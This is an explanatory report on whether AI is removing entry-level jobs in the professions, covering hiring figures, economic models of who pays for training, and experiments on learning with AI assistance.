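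English lawyers must be trained at work before they qualify. Most American states have no such rule, so a graduate whom no firm hires can pass the bar exam and practise alone without much training, though only 186 members of the class of 2025 went into practice alone. The loss of first jobs would therefore mainly reduce the number of new lawyers in England and their quality in America.

England and Wales has not yet seen a marked fall in new solicitors. The Solicitors Regulation Authority admitted 9,724 in the year to October 2026, against 9,747 the year before and 6,786 in 2017–18, according to its *Breakdown of routes to admission*. But admissions respond slowly to changes in hiring, because people who qualified in 2026 mostly started training two or more years earlier. The total also includes people who were already lawyers elsewhere, who made up 1,615 of the 2,600 people who qualified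 through the new exam in 2023–24. The rise in new solicitor apprenticeships, from 107 in 2017–18 to 1,350 in 2023–24, is a clearer sign of growth at entry level.

### Finance and accounting

First-year employees at investment banks, called analysts, have traditionally compared companies in spreadsheets and prepared slides overnight. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, remembers spending six hours as a young analyst charting share prices by hand, a job that now takes seconds (Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman Sachs intern acceptance rate falls below 1% for third straight year*). Ordinary software took over that task long ago, but AI can also write. Solomon says that six people used to take two weeks to draft a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public, and that AI can do 95 per cent of the job in minutes (Maidan, *AI could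 wipe out entire Wall Street teams*). Yet in 2025 junior bankers were still complaining that they had to do the dull work AI was supposed to do for them (Fortune (2025)).

Goldman planned to take on about 2,500 permanent entry-level employees in July 2026, down from more than 3,000 a year in 2021, during the pandemic hiring boom. Solomon says the new number matches the level before the pandemic. The bank also took 2,500 summer interns, 100 fewer than in 2025. Bank of America has about 2,000 interns, about as many as last year, according to eFinancialCareers (2026). Intern numbers are weaker evidence than permanent hires, and one managing director told eFinancialCareers off the record that this year's interns would be "lucky to get an offer at all".

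Goldman Sachs accepted about 5 per cent of internship applicants a decade ago. In 2025 it accepted 0.7 per cent of more than 360,000. The acceptance rate fell because applications rose sharply while the number of places changed little, though applicants may still feel that entry-level jobs are vanishing.

No bank has reported cutting its junior staff by two-thirds, despite frequent claims that banks will. Fortune traces one version of the claim to a 2024 New York Times report about what banks were considering. In 2026 Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner in McKinsey's AI consulting arm, told eFinancialCareers that he estimated banks were preparing to cut by the same fraction. Goldman's intake has fallen by about a sixth from an unusually high peak. The six largest American banks had about 10,600 fewer employees at all levels at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of about 1 per cent,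 according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026). Banking and management experts told Burleigh (2025), in *Is AI really killing finance and banking jobs?*, that AI's disruption of Wall Street was mostly "smoke and mirrors" for now. Solomon expects AI to reduce Goldman's intake somewhat over the next few years, but "probably not what you and I would call dramatically".

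The other large source of first jobs in finance is the Big Four accounting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Ward-Brennan (2026) explains in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* that the firms train thousands of British graduates a year and know that many will leave, but that leavers often rise at companies that later become clients. She reports that AI can now automate many of the tasks that used to define a graduate's job, and that all four firms have overhauled their training or are doing so.

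PwC's British firm took on about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025 (Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*). It had cut 200 places the year before, and Mousicos (2025), in *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*, linked the cut to AI. Marco Amitrano, who runs the firm, denies that AI is reducing its recruitment of young people. He blames economic instability and low investment, and expects hiring across the sector to recover. But the head of PwC's American firm says it is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan (2026), in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*).

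Ward-Brennan mentions another cause that doesn't depend on AI. Trained accountants are leaving their firms more slowly than usual, so there are fewer places to fill. The American payroll data in the previous section show the same slowdown in departures. If this explains much of the drop in graduate intakes, they should recover when experienced staff start changing jobs again.

### Engineering

Software firms used to give new engineers small bugs to fix, routine features to write and faulty code to track down. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* reports on March 2026 interviews with 14 people in South Korea about what has happened to this work. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience, and eight were students or recent graduates. The researchers describe a pattern they call "absorption", in which senior engineers use AI to do small tasks they once handed to juniors, so the tasks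 never reach beginners. The evidence is thin, because the researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts and the juniors had not yet started work. But absorption does explain why a firm might stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

The same paper cites a 25 per cent fall in entry-level job adverts at the fifteen largest American technology companies between 2023 and 2024, and a 43 per cent fall in adverts for all IT jobs in South Korea over the same period. Only 4.4 per cent of the Korean adverts were for beginners. Major Korean technology companies used to hire engineers in yearly groups through open competitions, but have mostly switched to hiring experienced people as they need them. Adverts are a poor measure of how many people were hired, and both sets of figures cover a time when technology companies were also recovering from a hiring boom.

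Software has the strongest evidence that AI is a cause of the decline in entry-level jobs, from Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot, though they also blame a wider slump. Writing software requires no licence, so beginners lack that protection and a firm can give all its simple work to experienced staff and machines.

Engineers who design bridges, buildings and water systems work under different rules. American states usually require an approved degree, two exams and about four years of experience, generally under licensed engineers, before they license someone as a professional engineer. Beginners produce calculations and drawings, and a licensed engineer checks and signs them, taking legal responsibility. As long as the law requires that signature, firms need new licensed engineers to replace those who retire, and they can get them only if someone employs graduates for about four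 years.

The work experience required for an engineering licence gives entry-level jobs only limited protection. Many engineers in manufacturing never need a licence, so the rule does not protect beginners in those jobs. It also sets how long a beginner must work, but not how many beginners a firm must employ. If AI lets a firm's engineers check twice as many designs, the firm might train half as many successors and still obey the law. The required years are also a weak guarantee of learning if beginners spend most of that time checking a machine's output.

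### Government

New officials draft briefings and letters, research policy and check applications against the rules. New government lawyers do much the same research and drafting as associates at law firms. AI can help with all of this. Axios reports that American judges have begun to use it to draft and summarise opinions, work they have often shared with recent law graduates. But the recent fall in government intakes has a simpler cause than AI.

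When the Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, law students who had already accepted jobs lost them a few months before they graduated. From 2018 to 2024 the federal government hired between 914 and 1,099 new law graduates a year, excluding those who worked for judges. It hired 692 from the class of 2025, a fall of 37 per cent, according to Gray and Taylor. Federal honours programmes, which recruit some of the strongest law graduates, took 317 people from the class of 2024 and 50 from the class of 2025. Agencies had withdrawn almost all of their offers in January, so AI cannot explain the fall.

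Public-interest employers, such as legal aid offices and charities, also hired about 475 fewer law graduates after the administration cut grants and contracts. In total, the American law class of 2025 found roughly 2,700 fewer jobs than the class of 2024. Public-interest employers and all levels of government together accounted for nearly 1,150 of that drop, and private practice for about 940. Law is the only one of these professions with a full count. Judicial clerkships, which the freeze did not cover, fell by 8.3 per cent to 3,253, still within their usual range.

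The federal workforce was already old when the freeze began. Before 2025, fewer than one in ten federal employees were under 30, compared with more than a fifth of all American workers. In February 2025 President Trump also told agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with some exceptions, and ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows programme. The programme had brought people with graduate degrees into government since 1977, giving them two years of work and training to prepare them for senior posts. The administration has since lifted the freeze, but Gray and Taylor still describe federal hiring as unsettled.

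Britain's equivalent is the civil service Fast Stream, which trains graduates for senior posts. In May 2022, ministers announced that they would pause it for at least a year as part of a plan to cut 91,000 civil service jobs. A new prime minister dropped that target in the autumn. Both decisions came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments can close or reopen their own entry routes at short notice for reasons of budget or ideology.

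### Entry-level jobs that ask for senior skills

Counting entry-level jobs can miss a change in who is able to fill them. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes PwC's 2026 AI Jobs Barometer, which analysed more than a billion job adverts. In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52 per cent of the skills new to entry-level adverts were ones that employers used to ask of experienced workers, such as leadership, strategic decision-making and managing relations with clients and colleagues. In the least exposed occupations the share was 7 per cent. PwC calls this change "seniorization". Since 2019, adverts for entry-level jobs that ask for such skills have risen by 35 per cent, while adverts for traditional entry-level jobs have fallen by 10 per cent.

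Total demand for beginners has still grown by this measure. PwC counted about 11 million early-career adverts worldwide in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018. Dan Priest, the chief AI officer of PwC's American firm, concludes that entry-level work is changing rather than disappearing. But growth has been much faster in occupations with little AI exposure, such as construction, plumbing and kitchen work. Between 2012 and 2025, the number of adverts multiplied by 4.7 in the least exposed quarter of occupations and by 1.9 in the most exposed quarter.

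Job adverts describe what employers would like, and an employer that asks a 22-year-old for leadership may settle for less. Asking for judgement is also different from asking for three years in a previous job, although most people acquire judgement at work. PwC's result also seems to conflict with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting AI did not pass senior tasks down to juniors. Both could be right if employers now want beginners who could do senior work but don't yet give them that work.

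If PwC is right, a firm could keep advertising "junior" posts but fill them with experienced people, as large American law firms did when they hired more associates from rivals than from law schools. The total number of adverts would then hold steady while new graduates were shut out. Experienced hires less easily inflate the intake figures at law firms and Goldman, because those figures mostly count people straight from university.

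| Field | Beginners' work that AI can now do in part | Recent intakes | Likeliest main cause so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Document review, due diligence, research, first drafts | Largest US firms down 7.5% for the class of 2025; English training contracts down 1.7%; barristers' pupillages at a record | Correction after a hiring boom, perhaps with some effect from AI |
| Finance and accounting | Slides, company comparisons, draft prospectuses | Goldman about 2,500, from over 3,000 in 2021; PwC UK level at about 1,300 after a cut of 200 | Weak economy and fewer departures |
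| Software engineering | Bug fixes, routine code | Technical hiring down about 29% at large firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review | AI and a wider slump |
| Licensed engineering | Calculations and drawings that a licensed engineer must sign | Little evidence either way | Licensing rules keep some demand for trainees |
| Government | Research, briefings, letters | New law graduates in US federal jobs down 37% for the class of 2025 | Political decisions |

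## Who pays for training when AI does the beginner's work?

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker analysed why firms hesitate to train people whom rivals can hire away. He distinguished skills useful to only one firm from general skills, such as drafting a contract, that any employer would value. He concluded that trainees would have to pay for general skills themselves by accepting low wages while they learned.

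Many firms seem to pay for training anyway. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), by Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo, lists the usual explanations: a trainee may have few other employers to choose from, rivals may not know how much training someone has had, and finding a new job takes time. Professional firms also had clients who paid for beginners' work. An American law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to Silicon Continent.

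### An employer's accounts

English masters in the eighteenth century often charged a premium, a fee for taking on an apprentice. Minns and Wallis (2011), in *Why did (pre-industrial) firms train?*, set out what a master would have to charge to break even. In simple form, over the whole term of training:

premium = wages + teaching costs + any leaving payment − value of the trainee's work

If the trainee's work covers the other items, the premium is zero. The full equation also discounts money that comes later and allows for the chance that the trainee leaves early.

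In a hypothetical three-year traineeship with no leaving payment, the employer pays 60 a year in wages and spends 40 a year on teaching, 300 in total. The trainee's work is worth 40 in the first year, 100 in the second and 160 in the third, also 300 in total.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and teaching | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Trainee's work before AI | 40 | 100 | 160 | 300 |
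| AI takes over 40% of that work | 24 | 60 | 96 | 180 |
| AI also raises third-year output | 24 | 60 | 216 | 300 |

If AI takes over 40 per cent of the trainee's work, the employer is 120 short. It could charge the trainee a premium of 120, or cut wages from 60 to 20 a year, which is probably too little to live on. It could stop teaching, which would save exactly 120, but then the job would no longer really be a traineeship. It could also try to keep the trainee after training. A trained worker who produces 96 a year and earns 60 leaves the employer 36 a year, so recovering the money would take more than three years. A rival could meanwhile offer the same person almost 96.

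AI could also close the gap by making trainees more productive once they know something. If it raises third-year output from 96 to 216, total output again equals total cost at 300. But the employer has to wait longer to recover its money. Before AI, a trainee who left after two years cost the employer 60. Now the loss is 116, and a third-year trainee who earns 60 and produces 216 has a strong reason to leave. So Becker's problem can get worse even when total output covers the cost.

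The example assumes that trainees' work used to pay for their training. If Harker is right that partners had to redo most of that work, it never covered the cost within the training period, and firms were already spending money to get future partners. AI would then remove less income than the table shows.

### Why the trainee stays

Garicano and Rayo argue that trainees don't leave early because employers deliberately teach slowly. In their model, an expert trains a novice who has no money, cannot borrow and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. If the expert taught everything at once, the novice would leave without paying. The most profitable plan is to teach a little for free, so that the novice can produce something, and then teach the rest just fast enough that the novice prefers to stay. The expert keeps everything the novice produces during training.

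A simplified version in which teaching costs nothing shows how much the expert gives away. Suppose that a fully trained person produces 100 a year, that both people discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and that training lasts *T* years. A novice stays only if finishing the training unpaid and then earning 100 a year is worth at least as much as leaving now and living on what they can already produce. So with *s* years of training left, the novice's output can be at most 100 × e^(−0.1*s*), where e is about 2.718. At that limit, output starts at 100 × e^(−0.1*T*) and grows by 10 per cent a year until it reaches 100.

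The novice's output grows as fast as the expert discounts it, so each year of training is worth the same to the expert at the outset. In total, *T* years are worth *T* × 100 × e^(−0.1*T*). A longer training adds years but makes each one worth less, because the novice starts from a lower level. Five years are worth 303, ten years 368 and fifteen years 335. Ten years is the expert's best choice, and the novice then starts at 100/e, or about 37. A different discount rate would change the length of training but not the starting point. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in the published version of the paper.

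Rayo has also studied, with Drew Fudenberg of MIT, why the early years involve so much drudgery. Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), an article from the business school where Rayo teaches, explains that experts want extra work in return for training at a time when novices know very little, so that work has to be menial. Rayo himself spent much of his time as a research assistant looking for typos for a professor he admired. On this view, much of the drudgery compensates the expert rather than teaching the novice. If AI takes it over, trainees may lose little of their education but most of what they can offer in return for it.

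### The expertise leverage ratio

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo add AI to the model. AI does the simplest work almost for free, so a novice is useful only after learning enough to outperform it. AI can also make a fully trained person more productive. Garicano and Rayo combine the two effects in the expertise leverage ratio, which is the value a fully trained person produces with AI divided by the value AI produces alone.

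The threshold for this ratio is e, which follows from the 1/e rule. In the simplified version, the expert would teach a novice up to an output of 37 for free anyway. If AI alone produces 20, every novice can beat it from the start, so nothing changes. AI interferes only when it produces more than 37, that is, when the ratio of 100 to AI's output falls below e. Garicano and Rayo prove that above this threshold, taking on a trainee is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

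Below the threshold, the expert has to give away more knowledge before the novice is useful, which leaves less to sell. Training gets shorter and earns the expert less. The table continues the example, still with a 10 per cent discount rate.

| AI's output alone | Graduate's output with AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 6.9 | 347 |
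| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 733 |

In this version the guarantee ends at a ratio of e, but traineeships do not suddenly collapse there. At a ratio of 2 the expert loses only about 6 per cent. In the last row the ratio is below e, yet the expert earns about twice as much as before AI because graduates are so much more productive. But as AI's own output approaches the graduate's, the value of training someone falls towards zero, and it stops covering the cost of teaching long before it gets there. If this happens across a whole profession, nobody trains its next generation. In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between AI's two effects.

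Shorter training is better for the trainee as long as somebody still offers it. In the third row of the table, the trainee works for about two years to pay for it instead of ten.

Nobody knows what the ratio is in law or banking. When the research group Epoch AI interviewed Garicano, he said the paper was pure theory and he hoped others would measure the ratio. His interviewer pointed out that AI had improved so much that an estimate made three years earlier would already have been useless, and Garicano agreed.

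The model also assumes that AI learns a profession from the bottom up, taking the beginners' tasks first. Garicano accepted that AI often fails at things people find easy, but he defended the assumption by arguing that people need to know more than the AI to catch its mistakes. He said things would be different if AI did the difficult parts and anyone could correct the rest. That situation would resemble the case of Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, whose job became easier to enter.

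### Who learns from whom

Garicano and Rayo's model has one expert and one novice, whereas in Ide's model novices compete to work for the best of many experts. Novices accept lower pay to work for a better expert because they will earn more later. But they can offer only their labour, so their pay cannot fall below zero. The best experts already pay nothing, and more novices still want to work for them than they can take.

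Ide uses a wage of zero to represent unpaid work and also salaried jobs with extreme hours, such as the 100-hour weeks of some junior bankers. He thinks the wage floor may help explain why the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6 per cent of applicants, though he acknowledges that differences in ability also lead firms to reject applicants.

Ide uses invented values to illustrate how growth can fall when automation moves novices to weaker experts, even though every novice still has a job. At first there are 1.7 novices for each working expert. Output is multiplied each generation by the square root of that number, so it grows by about 30 per cent. Automation cuts the number of novices per expert to 1.2, which lowers growth to about 10 per cent. When automation begins, output is 68 per cent higher than it would have been without it, but that advantage shrinks each generation and is gone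 by the third.

Novices would pay to keep the training places that the best experts cut, but they don't have the money. Those experts therefore have no reason to consider the income that the lost places would have produced in later generations. Ide shows that the total income of all generations can fall as a result, if people give enough weight to the future.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Ide cites research finding that economists who entered the job market in bad years started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers later. In Spain, young people whose first job happened to be at a larger firm earned more for years afterwards. Neither result concerns AI. According to press reports, graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but no study has yet tracked where the young people displaced by AI go.

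Automation can have the opposite effect if it saves experts time. Suppose a banker works on two deals at once with three juniors on each, so six people learn from the banker. AI then cuts each team to two juniors. If the banker still has time for only two deals, four juniors learn. If the banker can run four, eight do, and best practices spread faster than before.

Supervision time limits how many extra deals the banker can take on. If each junior takes a fixed number of hours to supervise, and six juniors fill the banker's week, the banker can never run more than three deals this way, however good the machines are. The number of juniors can rise only if AI also reduces the time needed to supervise each one. Ide thinks early evidence on AI fits a fall in training places better than a rise, because firms that adopted AI cut junior staff.

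New technology can also create work for beginners. Spreadsheets took over the arithmetic that clerks used to do, but created new tasks for junior analysts, such as cleaning up data and checking complicated formulas. In Ide's model, new tasks like these lead the best experts to hire more novices, and growth speeds up.

### When trainees can borrow

Good loans for trainees would fix the problem in Ide's model, but Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) find in *Immiserizing Automation* that training can decline even when everyone can borrow freely. Automating junior work lowers pay early in a career and raises it later, because experienced people become scarcer relative to the work that supports them. In their model, if senior workers earn 60 per cent of an industry's output, automation that cuts junior pay from 40 to 36 raises senior pay from 60 to about 64.

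The total is almost the same, but people value money less if it comes later, so some choose jobs that need no experience. The country ends up with fewer experienced workers. Long-run output falls if automation saves only a little money, but if it saves a lot, the productivity gains outweigh this loss.

People who are already senior when automation begins do best, since they get the higher pay and never earned the lower junior wage. Any policy that prevents the fall in output would therefore make someone worse off. These seniors also often decide how many juniors a firm hires.

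The evidence for this model comes from industrial robots in the United States. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average worker became older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. These results may be a poor guide to AI's effects in a law firm.

### Family money

If beginners' work no longer pays for their training, family money can pay for it instead. This is an inference, because none of these models distinguishes trainees with rich parents from those with poor ones. In the worked example, parents could pay the premium of 120 or add 40 a year to a wage of 20. In Ide's model, a novice with money could pay for a place with one of the best experts. In Garicano and Rayo's, a novice with cash could buy the knowledge at once and skip the years of work.

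Family money would therefore help to maintain the number of experts, but they would come from a narrower range of families. The range could narrow even if employers ignored family connections when hiring. In eighteenth-century England, parents paid premiums for apprenticeships, which kept many poor families out of the better trades.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a move from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", in which people buy time in realistic simulations of the work because no employer will pay them to do the work itself. AI could make such simulations cheap, and then family money would matter less.

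This inference may not hold. Large law firms and banks still pay beginners well, and minimum-wage laws limit how far most employers could cut wages. Firms with many applicants may still choose by ability, and selling places could damage their reputation with clients. Family money seems more likely to matter first where beginners already earn little or need an expensive qualification to be hired.

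### Other ways to pay

Ide suggests that governments could pay for training in the way they support medical residencies, the years of supervised hospital work that new American doctors must complete. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays teaching hospitals more than $10 billion a year towards the cost. Residents receive a salary, so this stage does not depend on family money, although the medical school before it is expensive.

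In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents that Medicare would support at most hospitals, and hospitals have kept adding posts at their own expense. This suggests that residents' work is valuable enough to cover much of the cost of their training, and that some of the subsidy pays for training that would happen anyway. We can't infer from this how many trainees a hospital would take if AI did most of their work. American hospitals have had to limit residents to an average of 80 hours a week since 2003. Rayo's model predicts that they will lengthen residencies to compensate, and he told Kellogg Insight that this was already happening in some places.

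Governments can also subsidise trainees' wages in other jobs. Silicon Continent describes a scheme in Singapore that refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide approved training. In the worked example, the refund would be worth 162 over three years, more than the missing 120. Garicano gives no evidence on whether the scheme has led firms to train more people. A government would also have to check that firms were actually teaching their trainees.

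A levy deals directly with Lovett's common pool by making all employers contribute to a training fund, so a firm that only hires people trained elsewhere no longer gets them for free. Since 2017, large British employers have paid a levy of 0.5 per cent of their wage bill above £3 million, which employers in England can spend on apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to about 376,000 the following year, though the government had changed other rules at the same time. Many employers then spent the money on courses for existing staff, including managers. But law firms could also use it for solicitor apprenticeships, which helps to explain why these have grown so quickly. The British experience suggests that a levy can pay for an open entry route, but only if the rules direct the money to beginners.

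Trainees could instead repay the cost later. Garicano told Epoch AI that lenders are wary because they cannot take a borrower's skills as collateral, so most education loans depend on government guarantees. If investors bought a share of a trainee's future earnings, the trainee would have less reason to work hard. The exception he could think of was football, where a club that signs a player pays a fee to the club that trained them. Law firms could in principle do the same when they recruit each other's associates.

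Some employers use contracts that require trainees to repay the cost of their training if they leave early. The economists Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks found that after a large American trucking firm introduced such contracts for new drivers, fewer drivers left after training and the firm made more money from training them. But they estimated that the contracts left the drivers worse off, partly because many had been too optimistic about the job. Repayment contracts also restrict some trainees more than others, because a trainee whose parents can pay the debt is free to leave. California has banned most such contracts signed since the start of 2026, except for state-approved apprenticeships.

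## Can people learn from AI what they used to learn in a first job?

If people can learn a profession from AI, the loss of first jobs matters much less, and so does who pays for training. Someone with no contacts or savings could become an expert at home. AI could also open the professions to more people without teaching them, by doing the hardest parts of the work and leaving the parts they can already do.

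### When automation lets more people in

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) bases its comparison of accounting clerks and inventory clerks on a formal model. The paper assumes that tasks run from simple to expert, that anyone who can do a harder task can also do an easier one, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks machines have not taken over. So only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation. That is why inventory work opened up when software took over its expert tasks, while accounting work, which lost mainly simple tasks, did not.

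To test this, they scored the words in official job descriptions. Technical terms, such as those from ornithology, are rare in ordinary writing and appear only in predictable places, and tasks described with many such terms tend to belong to better-paid jobs. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation lost or gained. Occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, but occupations whose remaining tasks needed less expertise tended to grow. A profession could therefore become easier to enter and still offer fewer jobs, if AI took over enough of its work.

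Even if a job becomes easier, more people can do it only if the law allows them to. AI might make some legal work simple enough for a school leaver, but anyone who wants to become a solicitor in England would still need to pass exams and complete two years of work experience.

The parts of a job that AI takes over also depend on the worker's seniority. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and plans strategy, and that the junior's tasks are usually more exposed to AI. Many experiments give juniors and seniors the same task and find that AI helps juniors more, but they can't show whether a firm would still give that task to a junior.

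### Doing better work with AI

In *Generative AI at work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies and relevant documents during each chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats so that its suggestions reflected what the best agents did.

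Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained most, according to the International Center for Law and Economics (2026). Agents with two months in the job who had the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six. Some of this gain came from learning, since agents who had used the assistant for long enough kept part of their extra speed when the system went down.

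Other gains last only while people use AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* that AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people while they used it, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI.

The better test of whether AI can replace the training in a first job is what people can do without AI, even if they will always have it. Someone who can work only by accepting AI's answers adds little to what AI could do alone, so an employer has little reason to pay them. They also can't do what Lovett calls substantive checking, which means noticing that a plausible answer is wrong.

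### What they can do afterwards without it

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI in maths lessons with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Some practised with their usual books and notes, some with a standard chatbot, and some with a chatbot tutor that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. During practice, pupils with the standard chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, and pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

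Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research at Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with AI. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports the difference as 0.738 standard deviations. At that difference, an average member of the AI group would have ranked about 23rd from the bottom among 100 people who worked without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either.

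Engineer's Codex, a programming blog, objects that the experiment tested a 35-minute tutorial with no follow-up, and that the quiz left out writing code, the skill AI helps with most. The second objection is weaker, because a programmer who can't read or debug code can't check what AI writes.

The same review describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate results but lowered later unaided results by about 0.42 standard deviations. The losses were mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that people improved less at logic puzzles when AI help was cheap than when they had none, although the difference was only weakly significant.

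*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite among 211 students. Studying without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and studying with AI raised them by about a quarter of a standard deviation more. The students took the test under supervision and without AI, and some of the benefit remained a week later. Students who had asked AI to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had used it to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

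Asking AI for explanations seems to help learning and asking for answers seems to harm it, but most of this evidence can't prove cause because the participants chose how to use AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who got which chatbot.

### Learning to read lung scans

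*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital, all new to diagnosing cancer from scans. The trainees heard a one-hour lecture, attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, and then judged whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. The AI outlined the suspicious lump and estimated the probability of cancer. On its own, it got 25 of the 30 scans right.

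In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned trainees to have AI in the workshop, while judging the scans, at both stages or at neither. The table shows the share of scans the trainees judged correctly.

| | Judged scans without AI | Judged scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The first column shows the gain from the AI workshop, about one scan in 30. In the second experiment, practising with AI had a larger benefit. Trainees who had AI for the first 15 scans got 87.7 per cent of the other 15 right without it, compared with 77.8 per cent for trainees who never had it.

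The AI gave these trainees its full answer, so a good tutor doesn't always have to withhold answers. But the trainees could see the scan and had to make the decision themselves, and the best performers won prizes. A programmer who asks for finished code, by contrast, can paste it in without reading it. The study by He and colleagues also tested people within a single short course, so it provides little evidence about skill after several years.

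They also simulated panels of three trainees who decided by majority vote. A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. Trainees who had learned from AI in the workshop did better individually than those who had not, but their mistakes overlapped slightly more than chance and ability would predict. Early practice with AI reduced the overlap. If a whole profession learned from the same few AI systems, its members might share blind spots even if they came from every kind of family background.

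### Trials with lawyers

In a trial described by Midwest Frontier AI, about a hundred second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, some from the start of their legal analysis and others only as a final editor. The students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Because both groups used AI, the trial is better evidence about when to use it than about whether to use it.

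AI can answer students' questions well. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred AI's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). Good teaching requires good answers, but the study didn't measure what students learned from them.

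*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to a first job. The researchers gave an AI drafting tool to a randomly chosen 90 of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Lawyers at a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI. After 90 days, drafts by lawyers with the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than drafts by those without it, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 65th percentile. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved more than senior ones.

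The researchers then gave everyone a patent draft full of errors to correct without AI. Seniors who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than other seniors. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, though more of them scored very well or very badly. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

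The study tested too few juniors to support so firm a conclusion. Only 24 took the unaided test, seven of them from the group without AI, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). A rough calculation suggests that chance could shift the measured difference by almost 0.9 standard deviations either way, so juniors might have gained as much as seniors or lost as much. Google also built the tool, ran the study, paid for it and employed all of Autor's co-authors.

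The result for juniors is also less discouraging than it sounds, because the comparison group spent the same three months doing their jobs without the AI tool. The juniors who had AI ended up no worse on average, so as far as such a small group can show, they learned about as much as they would have in the traditional way. But they still had a job, with clients and senior colleagues, so the trial didn't test whether people who never get one can learn as much from AI.

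### Clients, responsibility and colleagues

Experts can't put all their knowledge into words, as Polanyi observed, but a machine can learn patterns from examples without anyone explaining them. The support assistant passed on the best agents' habits this way. People can also learn from examples. *Coach not crutch* (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI wrote better ones without it a day later. They did no better than people who had only seen an AI-written example, so the improvement probably came from having a good example to copy.

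AI can therefore teach tacit knowledge when there are many examples with known outcomes, such as scans of patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. But much of what a junior lawyer picks up isn't recorded this way, like which points a partner leaves out of a letter or how to tell when a client has stopped listening. The outcome may also come too late to learn from. A badly worded patent claim, for example, may cause no trouble until somebody challenges it in court years later.

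AI could play a difficult client and let a trainee repeat the conversation twenty times, which no real client would allow. Nobody loses money if the trainee gets it wrong, so simulation is a good place to start, but people may prepare differently when a mistake would hurt someone and they would have to answer for it. None of these trials compared simulated practice with a real first job, so that difference in preparation is a plausible guess.

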